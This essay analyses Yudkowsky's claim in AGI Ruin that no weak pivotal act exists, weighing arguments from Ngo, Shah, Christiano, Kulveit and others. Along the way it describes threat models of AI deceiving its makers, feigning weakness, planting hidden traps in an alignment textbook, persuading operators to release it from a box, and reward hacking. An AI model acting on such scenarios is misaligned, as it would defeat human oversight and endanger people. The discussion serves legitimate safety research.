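Even an act that everybody wanted might need a dangerous AI. In point 8 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method of driving red cars also works on blue cars. He thinks that the skills for saving the world and for destroying it overlap in the same way. Together with point 11, on how an AI would learn, this gives the following argument:

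1. An AI can't learn a pivotal act by failing at it thousands of times, so it has to learn from smaller and safer tasks.
2. Only very general skills carry over from such tasks to something as large as a pivotal act.
3. An AI with skills that general could also do enormous harm.
4. So an AI that can perform a pivotal act isn't safe through weakness.

If the AI's skills don't carry over, it is useless, and if they do, it is dangerous.

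Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third premise is human history. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he suggests that our ancestors evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, and that the abilities they gained later turned out to be good for building nuclear power stations too. He adds that the brain has areas for vision and movement but none for designing cars, which people do with abilities that evolved for other things.

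Ngo replied that humans may be a misleading example. Because genes can pass on very little knowledge, each child has to learn almost everything again, so evolution favoured people who could learn anything. A neural network can keep what it has learnt, so the same pressure doesn't apply. Our ancestors also had to survive in a dangerous world and compete for power, whereas an AI might spend its entire training on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted these facts about human evolution but not Ngo's conclusion.

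They also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because it could do many different things without a specially designed part for each. Ngo thought it was also some evidence for his own side, since it could do some reasoning while pursuing few if any goals of its own. Both are right, because a system can be general in what it knows and still be poor at carrying out plans.

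Ngo imagined an AI that excels at experiments lasting a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week. Such a system might be very good at science but hopeless at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, but he doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, that turned out to handle about 4,000.

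The first premise has problems too. Christiano expects early AIs to carry out impressive projects by combining many smaller tasks, each of which they can practise with quick feedback, and by working in large teams that at first include many people. Similarly, thousands of engineers can together design an airliner that none of them could design alone, and none has to learn by designing airliners that fail. If a pivotal act can be divided up like this, no single AI has to go straight from safe practice to carrying out the whole act.

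A defender of the claim could answer that the team as a whole is then the dangerous system. This worry is more serious once the people have left. Christiano himself expects such projects to become increasingly automated, so the arrangement might start out safe but become much less so after a few years.

In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah suggests that if driving skill carries over from blue cars to red ones, good behaviour might also carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects the skill to carry over but not the good behaviour. Even if Shah were right, this wouldn't produce a weak pivotal act. The AI would be safe because of its goals, but it would still be able to kill everyone.

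Yudkowsky is careful about how much the argument proves. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that people could "in principle, sure" build a driver of red cars that was incapable of driving blue ones, but he doesn't expect training to find such a driver first. When Ngo wrote in a summary that an AI's search for solutions "is so general", Yudkowsky changed this to "is by default so general". Ngo also wrote that it would be very hard to keep the search within limits, and Yudkowsky changed this to "I don't currently see how to".

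These corrections make his position more plausible but weaker than his claim in point 7 that nothing like a weak pivotal act exists. If the skills overlap only by default, an AI that can save the world but not destroy it may be possible, and the argument shows only that developers are unlikely to build one in time.

### Is alignment research dangerous in itself?

Ngo's favourite candidate for a pivotal act was making progress on alignment faster than people can. If a harmless AI could show its makers how to align a powerful one, they could build the powerful one and use it to save the world, without needing to find a way to do so with a weak one.

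Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was one of the worst jobs to give an AI. He told Ngo he would rather have a superintelligence design tiny machines, which is already deadly if it goes wrong. An AI that solved alignment would probably have to write AI code and understand human psychology in enormous detail, which he considers even more dangerous.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked why solving an intellectual problem should be as dangerous as acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that the work itself is dangerous, however the AI does it. He imagined a time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or wishes, but if its operators might switch it off, and tiny machines that killed them would lead to more paperclips, it could output instructions for building those machines. He thinks the danger comes from how powerfully the time machine selects outcomes,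 so replacing it with an AI that only writes down plans wouldn't help.

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, tried to restate this. In his version, the parts of a working plan have to fit together, and the plan has to cope with obstacles. If one part trades five oranges for two apples and another trades two apples for four oranges, the plan wastes an orange. Plans that avoid such waste and keep events within a narrow range have what Yudkowsky calls "consequentialism", which means roughly that everything in them serves some outcome. Soares compared this with forming an accurate picture of a maze, which requires information about where the walls are, and said the point about the maze should feel "fairly tautological".

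If a plan counts as consequentialist when its parts work together to bring something about, then successful plans are consequentialist by definition, whatever we learn about AI. This seems to be what the critics were looking for, but it doesn't imply that there are no weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky also needs the premises that only a plan that is very powerful in this sense could save the world, and that anything able to produce such a plan could kill everyone. Soares suspected that Ngo accepted much of the point about plans but disagreed here, believing that people could save the world with something clumsier.

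Even on Yudkowsky's view, the danger can also depend on the kind of work the AI does. He told Ngo that if a computer-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would start working on that immediately. He thought an AI might be able to find such proofs by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be more dangerous than the proof-finding AI, but perhaps less dangerous than one that planned its own experiments.

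Yudkowsky says that no pivotal act uses only these safer abilities. He thinks most science is riskier than mathematics because the AI has to form theories about the real world, often has to plan experiments, and produces results that people must judge. Ngo thought that these were matters of degree, and that an AI might need only a little knowledge of cause and effect to do good research, but much more to run a company, let alone take over the world.

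"Alignment research" is too vague a phrase to settle which of them is right. Shah offered three more definite jobs in Shah and Yudkowsky:

- An AI assistant could inspect the parts of a neural network, experiment on them, and give each part a name that people can understand.
- It could rewrite the network as an ordinary computer program that people can read.
- It could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, so that developers could train the bad behaviour away or use the inputs as a test.

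None of these seems to require the power to kill everyone. Shah thought that an AI could know a lot about how neural networks connect to human ideas without being especially general or good at pursuing outcomes.

Yudkowsky objected that these assistants wouldn't help enough, not that they would be lethal. He said he could think of endless ideas for making neural networks easier to understand, and that if somebody tested sixty of them, perhaps three would work. But he expected those three to give better evidence that an AI was planning to kill everyone, without giving its makers a way to stop it from planning this. Shah pointed out that the third job he had proposed was meant to change the AI and not just inspect it, though he expected Yudkowsky to dismiss it as another trick with the training process.

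So the slogan that the danger lies in the work doesn't establish whether Shah's assistants are dangerous. If they are harmless, the question is whether enough such jobs would add up to a solution. Shah is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that they would.

A more ambitious plan might have an AI propose whole alignment methods for people to check. Christiano thinks this is more promising than Yudkowsky allows, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every kind of research. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if an expert took an hour to solve it.

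An alignment method may be harder to check than a solved sudoku, since it could work perfectly on today's AIs and fail on a more powerful one. Christiano partly concedes this when he says companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it in time. He still expects people to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems. But checking will help most when people can test a result before anyone's life depends on it.

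Even a correct method might not be pivotal, because a careless competitor could ignore it. Somebody would still have to make sure that everyone used the method, or use an aligned AI to stop those who didn't.

### What a failed search can show

Yudkowsky points out that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, although people have looked. If the other arguments don't rule one out, perhaps somebody should have found one by now.

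How much this proves depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be how likely someone thought it was, before the search, that a weak pivotal act existed, and let *s* be the chance that the search would have found one if it did exist. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a weak pivotal act exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding one that existed, its failure should lower her estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, her estimate should still be about 44%.

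Yudkowsky doesn't say how many people looked, for how long, or how many ideas they considered. They had a strong motive, since a weak pivotal act would have solved what many of them considered the most important problem in the world. His readiness to drop everything for a theorem shows that he had this motive too. He also told Ngo that he couldn't think of anything an AI barely smarter than a human could do to save the world, except build a friendly AI, which he had once tried to get people to do without AI's help.

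Ngo, however, said his ideas about pivotal acts were "not very specific", and ended their first conversation by saying he should think more about which ones he would be willing to defend. If one of Yudkowsky's best-prepared opponents hadn't yet thought hard about the question, *s* was probably not close to 90%.

Christiano makes a similar complaint about alignment research in general. Society has put very little effort into it, and he thinks MIRI would have failed at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people correct it is therefore not much evidence that none exists. Finding a weak pivotal act may be a different sort of problem, but the group looking for one, MIRI and its readers, was also small.

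They were also looking for uses of machines that nobody had built. Someone in 1950 who couldn't think of a good use for a laser, which didn't exist yet, would have had little reason to conclude that lasers were useless. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is rightly open-minded about tricks future AIs might discover, but much less open-minded about solutions future people might discover.

Some people may also have found candidates and kept quiet. Yudkowsky won't name the pivotal act he has in mind, for political reasons. People would have less reason to hide a *weak* pivotal act, which by definition doesn't need a dangerous AI, but proposing one could still embarrass them.

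A failed search is more informative if the ideas keep failing for the same reason. If twenty inventors show an engineer their perpetual motion machines and each one breaks the same law of physics, she can be fairly sure the twenty-first will too before she looks at it. Yudkowsky compares people who think they have found a way round the dangers of powerful planning to such inventors. But the opposition and generalisation arguments he relies on are much less certain than the engineer's law, which is extremely well tested.

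He also thinks there was never any reason to expect a weak pivotal act to exist. If so, *p* was low from the beginning. Someone who started with *p* at 5% and had little faith in the search, with *s* at 20%, would end up at about 4%. She would be nearly as confident as Yudkowsky, but almost none of her confidence would come from the failed search.

### Systems of middling strength

Some critics think it is wrong to divide AIs into weak ones and deadly ones. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) traces many disagreements about AI safety to whether people imagine progress as a cliff or as a steep slope. If progress is a cliff, an AI can either both kill people and help with alignment, or do neither. If it is a slope, there must be systems in between. One might be fairly general and slightly better than people in some useful field, but still bad at planning to kill everyone.

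Kulveit thinks that points 7 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*, among others, rely heavily on there being a cliff. He gives the example of developers who keep testing an AI during training to see whether it tries to deceive them. On a slope, they would see it lie badly before it could kill them, and could stop to find out what had gone wrong.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's claim doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, since AI can reach the danger threshold before the usefulness threshold even if it improves gradually. The reply is correct, because systems of middling ability may be able to kill everyone without being able to save anyone. Kulveit's example works because he imagines a system that becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

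Even smooth improvement may be too fast to help. Another commenter asked how a sudden jump would differ in practice from an AI improving smoothly from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that sensible developers would notice and stop the training around human level. Someone else objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving, much as some animals pretend to be injured or dead.

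Kulveit's better answer is that the danger threshold depends partly on the world's defences. No single AI could kill everyone when he wrote, and he suggested trying to keep it that way as AI improved. An AI that could cause a deadly epidemic in a world without vaccines might be unable to in a world that could make and distribute a new vaccine within days. If defences improve quickly enough, an AI could be much more capable than today's and still be weak in Yudkowsky's sense.

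The commenter doubted that people would build all the defences they needed against plagues, nuclear war, attacks on the power grid and much else. Some defences may be harder to build than the weapons they are meant to stop. People would also have to obey the law and worry about whether to trust their own AIs, whereas a rogue AI would have neither problem.

These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't make the project hopeless. Suppose there are six dangers, and people have a 90% chance of being ready for each, independently of the others. The chance that they are ready for all six is about 53%. But the commenter thought people would probably survive any single failure except a failure to defend against microscopic machines. Ignoring that exception, the chance of at most one failure is about 89%. The real figures could be far better or far worse, and the chances are unlikely to be independent.

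Christiano also expects the world to change before any AI can overpower it. Earlier AIs will already have taken many of the opportunities a rogue AI could have used to grow explosively, which would raise the danger threshold. But he pointed out in an online exchange about pivotal acts that this also makes it harder for any one AI to do something decisive, so the usefulness threshold would probably rise too. It isn't obvious which threshold would rise faster.

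In the same exchange, he wrote that many kinds of limited AI could greatly speed up research. He thinks AIs will be able to suggest ideas, spot problems and propose improvements well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be speeding up alignment research a great deal too.

Faster alignment research may not be enough if AI speeds up dangerous work equally. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment needs another twenty years of research and dangerous AI needs only ten. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment will take ten years and dangerous AI will take five, so dangerous AI will still arrive first. When a reader made roughly this objection, Christiano replied that he didn't need AI to help alignment more than it helped everything else, because he also expected it to help people negotiate agreements, enforce laws and defend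 themselves. That help would do the most good if those jobs would otherwise take the longest. If the bottleneck were something AI couldn't speed up, such as an election or a treaty vote, faster research could make matters worse.

Christiano thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided, and he doesn't claim to have found a weak pivotal act. But if limited AIs can be as useful as he expects before any of them is dangerous, Yudkowsky is wrong about the order in which AI abilities develop, even if nothing those AIs do counts as pivotal.

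### The same words in a different world

All of these arguments could fail without any change in the meaning of "weak" or "pivotal". Rival developers could become frightened enough to welcome a harmless AI that helped them police one another, and then nobody would have to defeat them. Alignment research could turn out to consist mostly of small jobs that people can check. Somebody could name a weak pivotal act tomorrow, and then the years in which nobody had named one would no longer be evidence that none exists.

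The generalisation argument could fail as well, and Yudkowsky told Ngo what sort of discovery would count against it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and it wasn't dangerous. Yudkowsky said that if designing microscopic machines were no different in kind from this, "we could maybe just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", a successor that did not yet exist. He didn't believe the two tasks were the same in kind, and whether a narrow AI could design such machines is still in dispute. But he was describing a weak AI that does something pivotal, and he rejected it because of what he thought the work required, not because the definitions ruled it out.

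Unlike the other reasons, the premise that successful plans are consequentialist may well be true by definition. But on its own it doesn't establish how powerful a plan has to be to save the world, or whether a harmless AI could come up with one.

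## Are proposed counterexamples refuted or defined away?

Even if the claim that no weak pivotal act exists is false, its defenders could avoid refutation by redefining "weak" or "pivotal" each time somebody proposes such an act, so that the proposal no longer counts. Their responses to actual proposals are the evidence for whether they do this.

### Refuting a negative

The reader who asked in 2022 how anyone could be so confident about the claim argued that "it's hard to prove a negative". This is often true. To prove that no wolves live wild in Scotland, you would have to search the whole country at once, in case a wolf moved. Other negatives are easy to prove. You can prove that there is no wolf in a room by looking, and mathematicians can prove that no even number above two is prime. But nobody can search through everything an AI might do, so the reader had good grounds for doubting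 Yudkowsky's confidence.

A single counterexample can refute a negative claim, as one wolf would refute the claim that there are no wolves. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists can state their laws as negative claims. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine, and one working machine would refute the law. But no failed search could refute the claim that such a machine exists somewhere.

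In this debate, then, the hard claim to refute is that a weak pivotal act exists but nobody has thought of it yet. However many candidates fail, its supporters can always hope for another.

A single example can settle the matter only if people agree that it is a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky's critics suspect that he would say no example they proposed qualifies.

### No true Scotsman

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper argued that people can always save a theory from refutation by adding a convenient assumption or reinterpreting the theory, but that this makes the theory less scientific. His example was Marx's theory of history. He thought it had made testable predictions that failed, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

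He accepted that scientists may change what a term means if the change is useful, but he wanted them to treat the result as a new theory and test it again.

The philosopher Antony Flew gave the best-known example of the abuse in *Thinking about Thinking* (1975). A Scotsman reads about a shocking crime in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen. He then decides that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing, rather than admit his mistake.

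At first, "Scot" meant someone from Scotland, and anybody could check where a criminal came from. The man then makes not committing such crimes part of being a "true Scotsman", so no crime can prove him wrong. This is cheating because he changes the meaning after hearing about the exception, in order to get rid of it. If he had said from the beginning that he meant only members of his chess club, his claim would have been less interesting but fair. He could also fairly have replied that the newspaper was wrong and the criminal came from Carlisle, in England.

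This suggests testing whether the reasons Yudkowsky and his defenders give for rejecting a candidate could be false while the words keep their meanings. "He came from Carlisle" could be false, but "he isn't a true Scotsman" can't be once the speaker has redefined "true Scotsman" to exclude him.

The wording of the claim has changed twice, and neither change looks like an attempt to save it from counterexamples. Arbital restricted "pivotal" to good events months before Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. MIRI later changed "act" to "use". Because people can use an AI that doesn't act, this change, if anything, makes the claim broader and therefore easier to refute.

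### A machine that proves theorems

Arbital describes a dialogue in which two characters, Alice and Bob, want to use an AI they don't trust and keep thinking of ways its answers might do harm. They end up with an AI that can only prove theorems they have chosen in advance, using Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Another program checks each proof and then throws it away, so nobody reads what the AI wrote, and Alice and Bob learn only that the theorem has a proof.

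A safer way of using a powerful AI than asking it only whether theorems have proofs is hard to imagine. But Alice and Bob can't think of a theorem that would save the world if they knew it had a proof. One could object that the machine would advance mathematics, which alignment researchers use. Arbital replies that the world would still be in just as much danger as before.

The machine doesn't count as pivotal partly because the definition is narrow; a looser one that covered anything helpful would include it. But Arbital adopted the narrow definition in advance, and the machine could still meet it. According to Arbital, some reader might think of a "spectacularly clever use" for the machine tomorrow, and MIRI would then make it a high-priority subject for research. Flew's Scotsman, by contrast, did not say before he opened the paper that one criminal from Aberdeen would change his mind.

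Although a promise like this is easy to make when nobody has proposed a theorem, the reason for rejecting the machine is that nobody knows of a suitable one, and one person with a good idea could change that.

### Talking people round

Yudkowsky's own example of a proposal that fails is letting GPT-4 argue with people on Twitter to improve public debate. He made this prediction nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Even if somebody stopped Facebook's researchers, he expected "some eager open-source collaborative" to destroy the world a year later instead. He would have been wrong if better arguments had led voters to demand a ban and governments had enforced it everywhere.

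He also dismisses the idea as "Overton-abiding", or respectable. This is more suspicious, because every respectable proposal would fail automatically if being outside the Overton window were part of what he meant by "pivotal". A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* was unsure whether he meant this, and summarised his view as being that pivotal acts are "(necessarily?)" outside the window. But in *AGI Ruin* he says only that the *known* ones are outside it and that he expects them to stay there, which is a forecast about politics that could turn out to be wrong.

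Another proposal from 2022, which didn't involve AI, was to talk to a few important people, such as the heads of the top AI laboratories. The commenter who suggested it wondered why anyone thought the world needed something as violent as burning every GPU when talking might be enough. The commenter thought there must be hundreds of pleas, compromises and bargains to try before concluding that the answer was "nanobots".

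Even if the talks succeeded, they wouldn't be a counterexample, because people can hold them without an AI. Yudkowsky had put this condition into point 7 before the commenter wrote, so he didn't add it to dodge the suggestion. Successful talks would still refute his claim in point 4 that people can't just decide not to build AGI.

The person who answered the commenter argued that the talks would fail and didn't mention the condition. They said the American and Chinese governments both see AI as a competitive advantage, so anyone who signed an agreement would have an enormous incentive to cheat, and it is hard to verify that nobody is doing AI research. A ban on making GPUs might be easier to verify, but it would create many more opponents and would need the support of every relevant government. The job, they wrote, was to "uproot the entire AI research field", not to "tell Deepmind to cool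 it".

These objections are all factual. For example, new ways to detect secret AI projects would weaken the objection about cheating without changing any definitions.

### Ten mathematicians in a box

A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply to Yudkowsky proposed the most detailed candidate, a future language model with the ability of ten copies of Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, working for twenty years. Its makers would cut it off from the outside world and ask it for a textbook on alignment, which experts would check before anyone relied on it.

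The proposer thought that such a model could probably solve alignment but would find it much harder to sneak a malicious error past the experts. Humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should overtake them at mathematics long before it did at lying.

As further safeguards, the makers could reset the model, have it write the textbook ten times, and compare the results. They could switch off parts of it to see how its answers changed, or ask it to write papers in which researchers "discover" malicious proofs in its textbook.

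Suppose each textbook had a 30% chance of containing the same hidden trap. If these chances were independent, the probability that all ten contained it would be about six in a million. But the same model would have written all ten, so the chances might be far from independent, in which case agreement among the textbooks wouldn't prove much.

One objector expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would also be far better than people at hacking, and would understand its operators well enough to plan around them. To the objector, persuading them to open the box seemed much easier than solving alignment. The objector also thought that most alignment research doesn't consist of proving difficult theorems, and that the AI would have to understand agents and deception because the subject is full of both. Someone else added that a design for an aligned AI is useless if hackers can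 take the AI over, so the textbook's author would need a superhuman grasp of security, and would then surely be superhuman at deception too.

The proposer replied that people can be brilliant at the mathematics of security without the social knowledge to deceive anyone. Another participant hoped for an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at anything else dangerous. The original objector answered "I agree!" and added that the AI's makers would probably have to watch and shape its thinking from the inside, because a box alone wouldn't be nearly safe enough.

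Nobody could agree to this while believing that a useful but harmless AI was a contradiction in terms. The objector had said "I'm suspicious that your region exists", meaning the range of ability in which an AI is clever enough to help but not to escape. That suspicion would make no sense if the region were impossible by definition, like a married bachelor.

Yudkowsky's own argument against checking an AI's work, in point 30 of *AGI Ruin*, comes closer to a trick with words. It follows from the definition that the AI must know something people don't, because otherwise they could perform the pivotal act without it. But he then concludes that people won't be competent to work out what the AI's plan would do, which doesn't follow, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, such as the solution to a hard sudoku.

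He would be defining the textbook away if that were his only argument, but he also argues that a plan takes effect in a world people only partly understand. In his example, someone from the thirteenth century who is shown the correct design for an air conditioner can't tell from it why the air would come out cold, because they don't know the physics.

They could, however, build the machine and feel the air coming out of it. This would show them that it cooled the air, but not whether the gas inside would poison them if it leaked. Some claims in an alignment textbook might likewise be safe to test and others not, and the proposal depends on how many of the important ones are safe to test.

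### The AI immune system

Critch's "AI immune system" is harder to classify because he didn't offer it as a weak pivotal act. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there are none, and used the system as an example of something many states and companies could build piece by piece. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes making the whole internet far more secure and building a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch said the idea needed a lot more detail, and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe.

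Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite every system to withstand even Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory. He also asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He argued that plans sound less scary when they are vague, so Critch would have to make his plan more specific before anyone could judge whether it was less scary than burning all GPUs.

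He hadn't refuted the proposal or redefined anything. But someone who is never satisfied with the details can avoid losing the argument by always asking for more.

The discussion that followed suggests the missing details mattered. One commenter, who knew a lot about hardware, thought Yudkowsky was wrong to worry about Rowhammer, because the attacker has to know exactly what hardware and software the target uses, get a program running on it, and keep it running for minutes or days without crashing the machine. The commenter also argued that people can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, for example by making the code unchangeable and having three machines vote on every result.

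Someone asked whether a system that hunted for rogue AIs could be this secure, since it would have to analyse vast amounts of information and accept regular updates. The hardware commenter couldn't answer without knowing what the system would look for, what information it would receive and who would run it. The commenter also suspected that the pulse devices would effectively be missiles, so a false alarm might lead the United States to fire one at China or Russia. So even this commenter, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about Rowhammer, found the plan too vague to evaluate.

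Yudkowsky doesn't meet this standard himself, because he won't describe the easier pivotal act he has in mind. So nobody can check whether it needs a dangerous AI.

In another exchange, someone proposed a way to control AGIs that had escaped onto the internet and countries developing AGI recklessly. A sceptic called this "obviously impossible in real life" but promised to "change how I speak of pivotal acts" if anybody did it. The sceptic suggested starting with something easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Such a ban wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, but it would be evidence that governments can cooperate better than he expects.

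| Candidate | Condition it was said to fail | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that only proves theorems | It must stop other AGIs | Nobody knows a theorem that would help enough | Rejected on the facts, under a narrow definition fixed in advance |
| GPT-4 improving public debate | It must stop other AGIs | Competitors would carry on | Rejected on the facts |
| Persuading laboratory leaders | It must stop other AGIs | The talks would fail | Rejected on the facts; also excluded by the earlier condition that people can't already do it |
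| Boxed AI that writes a textbook | The AI must be harmless | An AI that good could probably hack or deceive its makers | Disputed on the facts; one step in point 30 comes close to defining it away |
| AI immune system | None in particular | The plan was too vague | Not judged |

No one in these cases changed the meaning of a word to rule out a candidate. Ruling out the nanobots in *Is this a weak pivotal act* required both the definition and the belief that only a dangerous AI could design them.

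The published candidates may not be the best ones. Mowshowitz says that if he had an idea he thought would work, he wouldn't write about it. One of his readers wanted a document listing the twenty most common proposals with their strengths and weaknesses, or a private essay contest in which trusted judges would read ideas too sensitive to publish. Either would make it easier to see whether people reject candidates for consistent reasons. At present the reasons are scattered across comment threads, where someone could judge two proposals by different standards without anybody noticing.

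### Stories of doom

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky's whole theory of AI is impossible to test. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Soares. They don't discuss weak pivotal acts, but their charge matters here because Yudkowsky relies on the same theory when he argues that any AI useful enough to save the world would be dangerous.

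According to the book, AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with goals very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a theory about how training works to predict something about existing AIs, even without a superintelligence to test it on. If it doesn't, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily they could be made to act friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

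The critics don't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims were always too vague to be wrong. Reinterpreting them would be the "No True Scotsman" move that Flew described. Vague claims, like a horoscope's, wouldn't need reinterpreting because they would fit any outcome from the start.

They also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. And they think the book's own evidence counts against the theory. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", for instance, it was imitating a human being, so they don't see why this is a sign of alien goals. But if evidence counts against a theory, the theory isn't unfalsifiable. The two complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky once held a version that predicted visible plotting and then retreated to one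 that predicts nothing.

Five months before ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky wrote in point 13 of *AGI Ruin* that many problems would not appear while AIs were still too weak to be dangerous. His main example was an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. He may be wrong about this, but he didn't invent the argument to explain away friendly chatbots.

The prediction is still very convenient for him, because it means that good behaviour in today's AIs hardly counts against his theory. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody can rule that out, but it would be silly to believe it without specific evidence.

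S.K. defends this part of the theory in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage reply to the essay. S.K. argues that no known AI could take over the world or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. The lack of attempts so far therefore doesn't show that an AI wouldn't try if it could succeed.

The cashier's good behaviour is still some evidence. Suppose 90% of friendly AIs would behave well at this stage, and so would 80% of hostile ones, because they know they can't win. Someone who initially thought an AI equally likely to be friendly or hostile should, after seeing it behave well, put the chance that it is friendly at about 53%. If only 10% of hostile AIs could hide their hostility, that chance would be 90%. Yudkowsky and his critics therefore disagree partly about how well a weak but hostile AI could control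 itself, which researchers can investigate.

S.K. also says that one could reject the theory if extremely powerful AIs were impossible, if people could align them by testing weaker ones, or if alignment carried over easily from one AI to the next. The theory is therefore less immune to evidence than the critics suggest.

Others objected to the demand for evidence. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that if a future technology logically implies certain risks, it is silly to reply that nobody has observed them yet. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce the bad behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a reasonable complaint, but a logical argument doesn't establish its own premises. Yudkowsky's premises about what training does to an AI's goals are claims about the world, so he needs evidence for them.

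Some of his supporters credit him with predicting the misbehaviour of today's AIs. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had seen similar misbehaviour before he wrote about the subject. In a 1998 experiment, they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Because people in the field already knew about this kind of behaviour, predicting it gives his theory little support.

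Both sides may interpret the same AI's behavior differently. Yudkowsky claims in point 19 that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than the data it receives about them. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) originally cited a conversation with the chatbot Claude as evidence against this. A reader objected that Claude's answers were consistent with it caring about either the world or only its data. The author withdrew the passage but still thought Yudkowsky's argument was weak.

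### Shallow thoughts

"Shallow" would be easier to abuse than "weak" or "pivotal". In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difference between shallow thinking, which roughly means recombining patterns from a huge number of examples, and the deep thinking that produces new ideas. Yudkowsky believes that saving the world takes deep thinking and that deep thinking is dangerous. If he described everything an AI did safely as "shallow", no AI could be a counterexample.

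Yudkowsky was aware of the problem of defining counterexamples away. People used to complain that as soon as a machine could do something, everyone stopped calling it AI. He described a "very valid sibling" of this complaint, which is that the tasks AI masters surprisingly early are exactly the ones that turn out to need only shallow thinking.

Ngo tried to get Yudkowsky to commit to a test by asking what people in the bottom tenth for intelligence could do that GPT-3 couldn't. Yudkowsky suggested inventing a hand axe without ever having seen one. When Ngo asked whether such people really invent hand axes, Yudkowsky replied that if they didn't, GPT-3 certainly didn't. Ngo then imagined a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new, and Ngo doubted that most professors had ever made a new one. Well-reviewed scientific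 papers wouldn't settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky doesn't trust the reviewers.

Ngo didn't think this position was unreasonable, but he thought it made it harder to find a test on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. This is the conversation's best support for the critics. Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't recall any particular predictions from 2008 to 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI.

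But he did make some commitments. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 wouldn't produce reasonable and correct science papers, and largely expected the same of GPT-5. He would be astonished if AI could develop nanotechnology before it could keep up with the best human mathematicians, or by thinking trillions of thoughts that were all too shallow for it to notice that humans exist. He could imagine an AI doing good science with ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he didn't expect it. He also accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for his opponents.

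All of these predictions could turn out to be false even if "shallow" keeps the same meaning. An AI that designed nanotechnology the way he described would also be a strong candidate for a weak pivotal act, because an AI unaware of people could hardly plot against them.

Soares, who was moderating again, thought the two men disagreed mainly about whether deep, general thinking quickly makes AIs frightening, and about how easy it would be to end the period of danger with politics or "nonscary AI systems alone". The second disagreement includes whether a weak pivotal act exists. Soares wanted to keep discussing the first because he suspected the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance strategies. Such strategies would be irrelevant if the second disagreement were only about words.

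### Tests that come too late

Suppose a shop sells you a parachute and tells you that it will open. You can test this conclusively by jumping out of an aeroplane, but if the parachute fails, it will be too late to ask for another one. The shop's claim is falsifiable, but you need to know whether it is true before you run the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone can also be proven wrong. It would be false if somebody built one and people survived, though if it were true, no one would be left to confirm it. Refusing to run this test because it could kill everyone is not dodging evidence.

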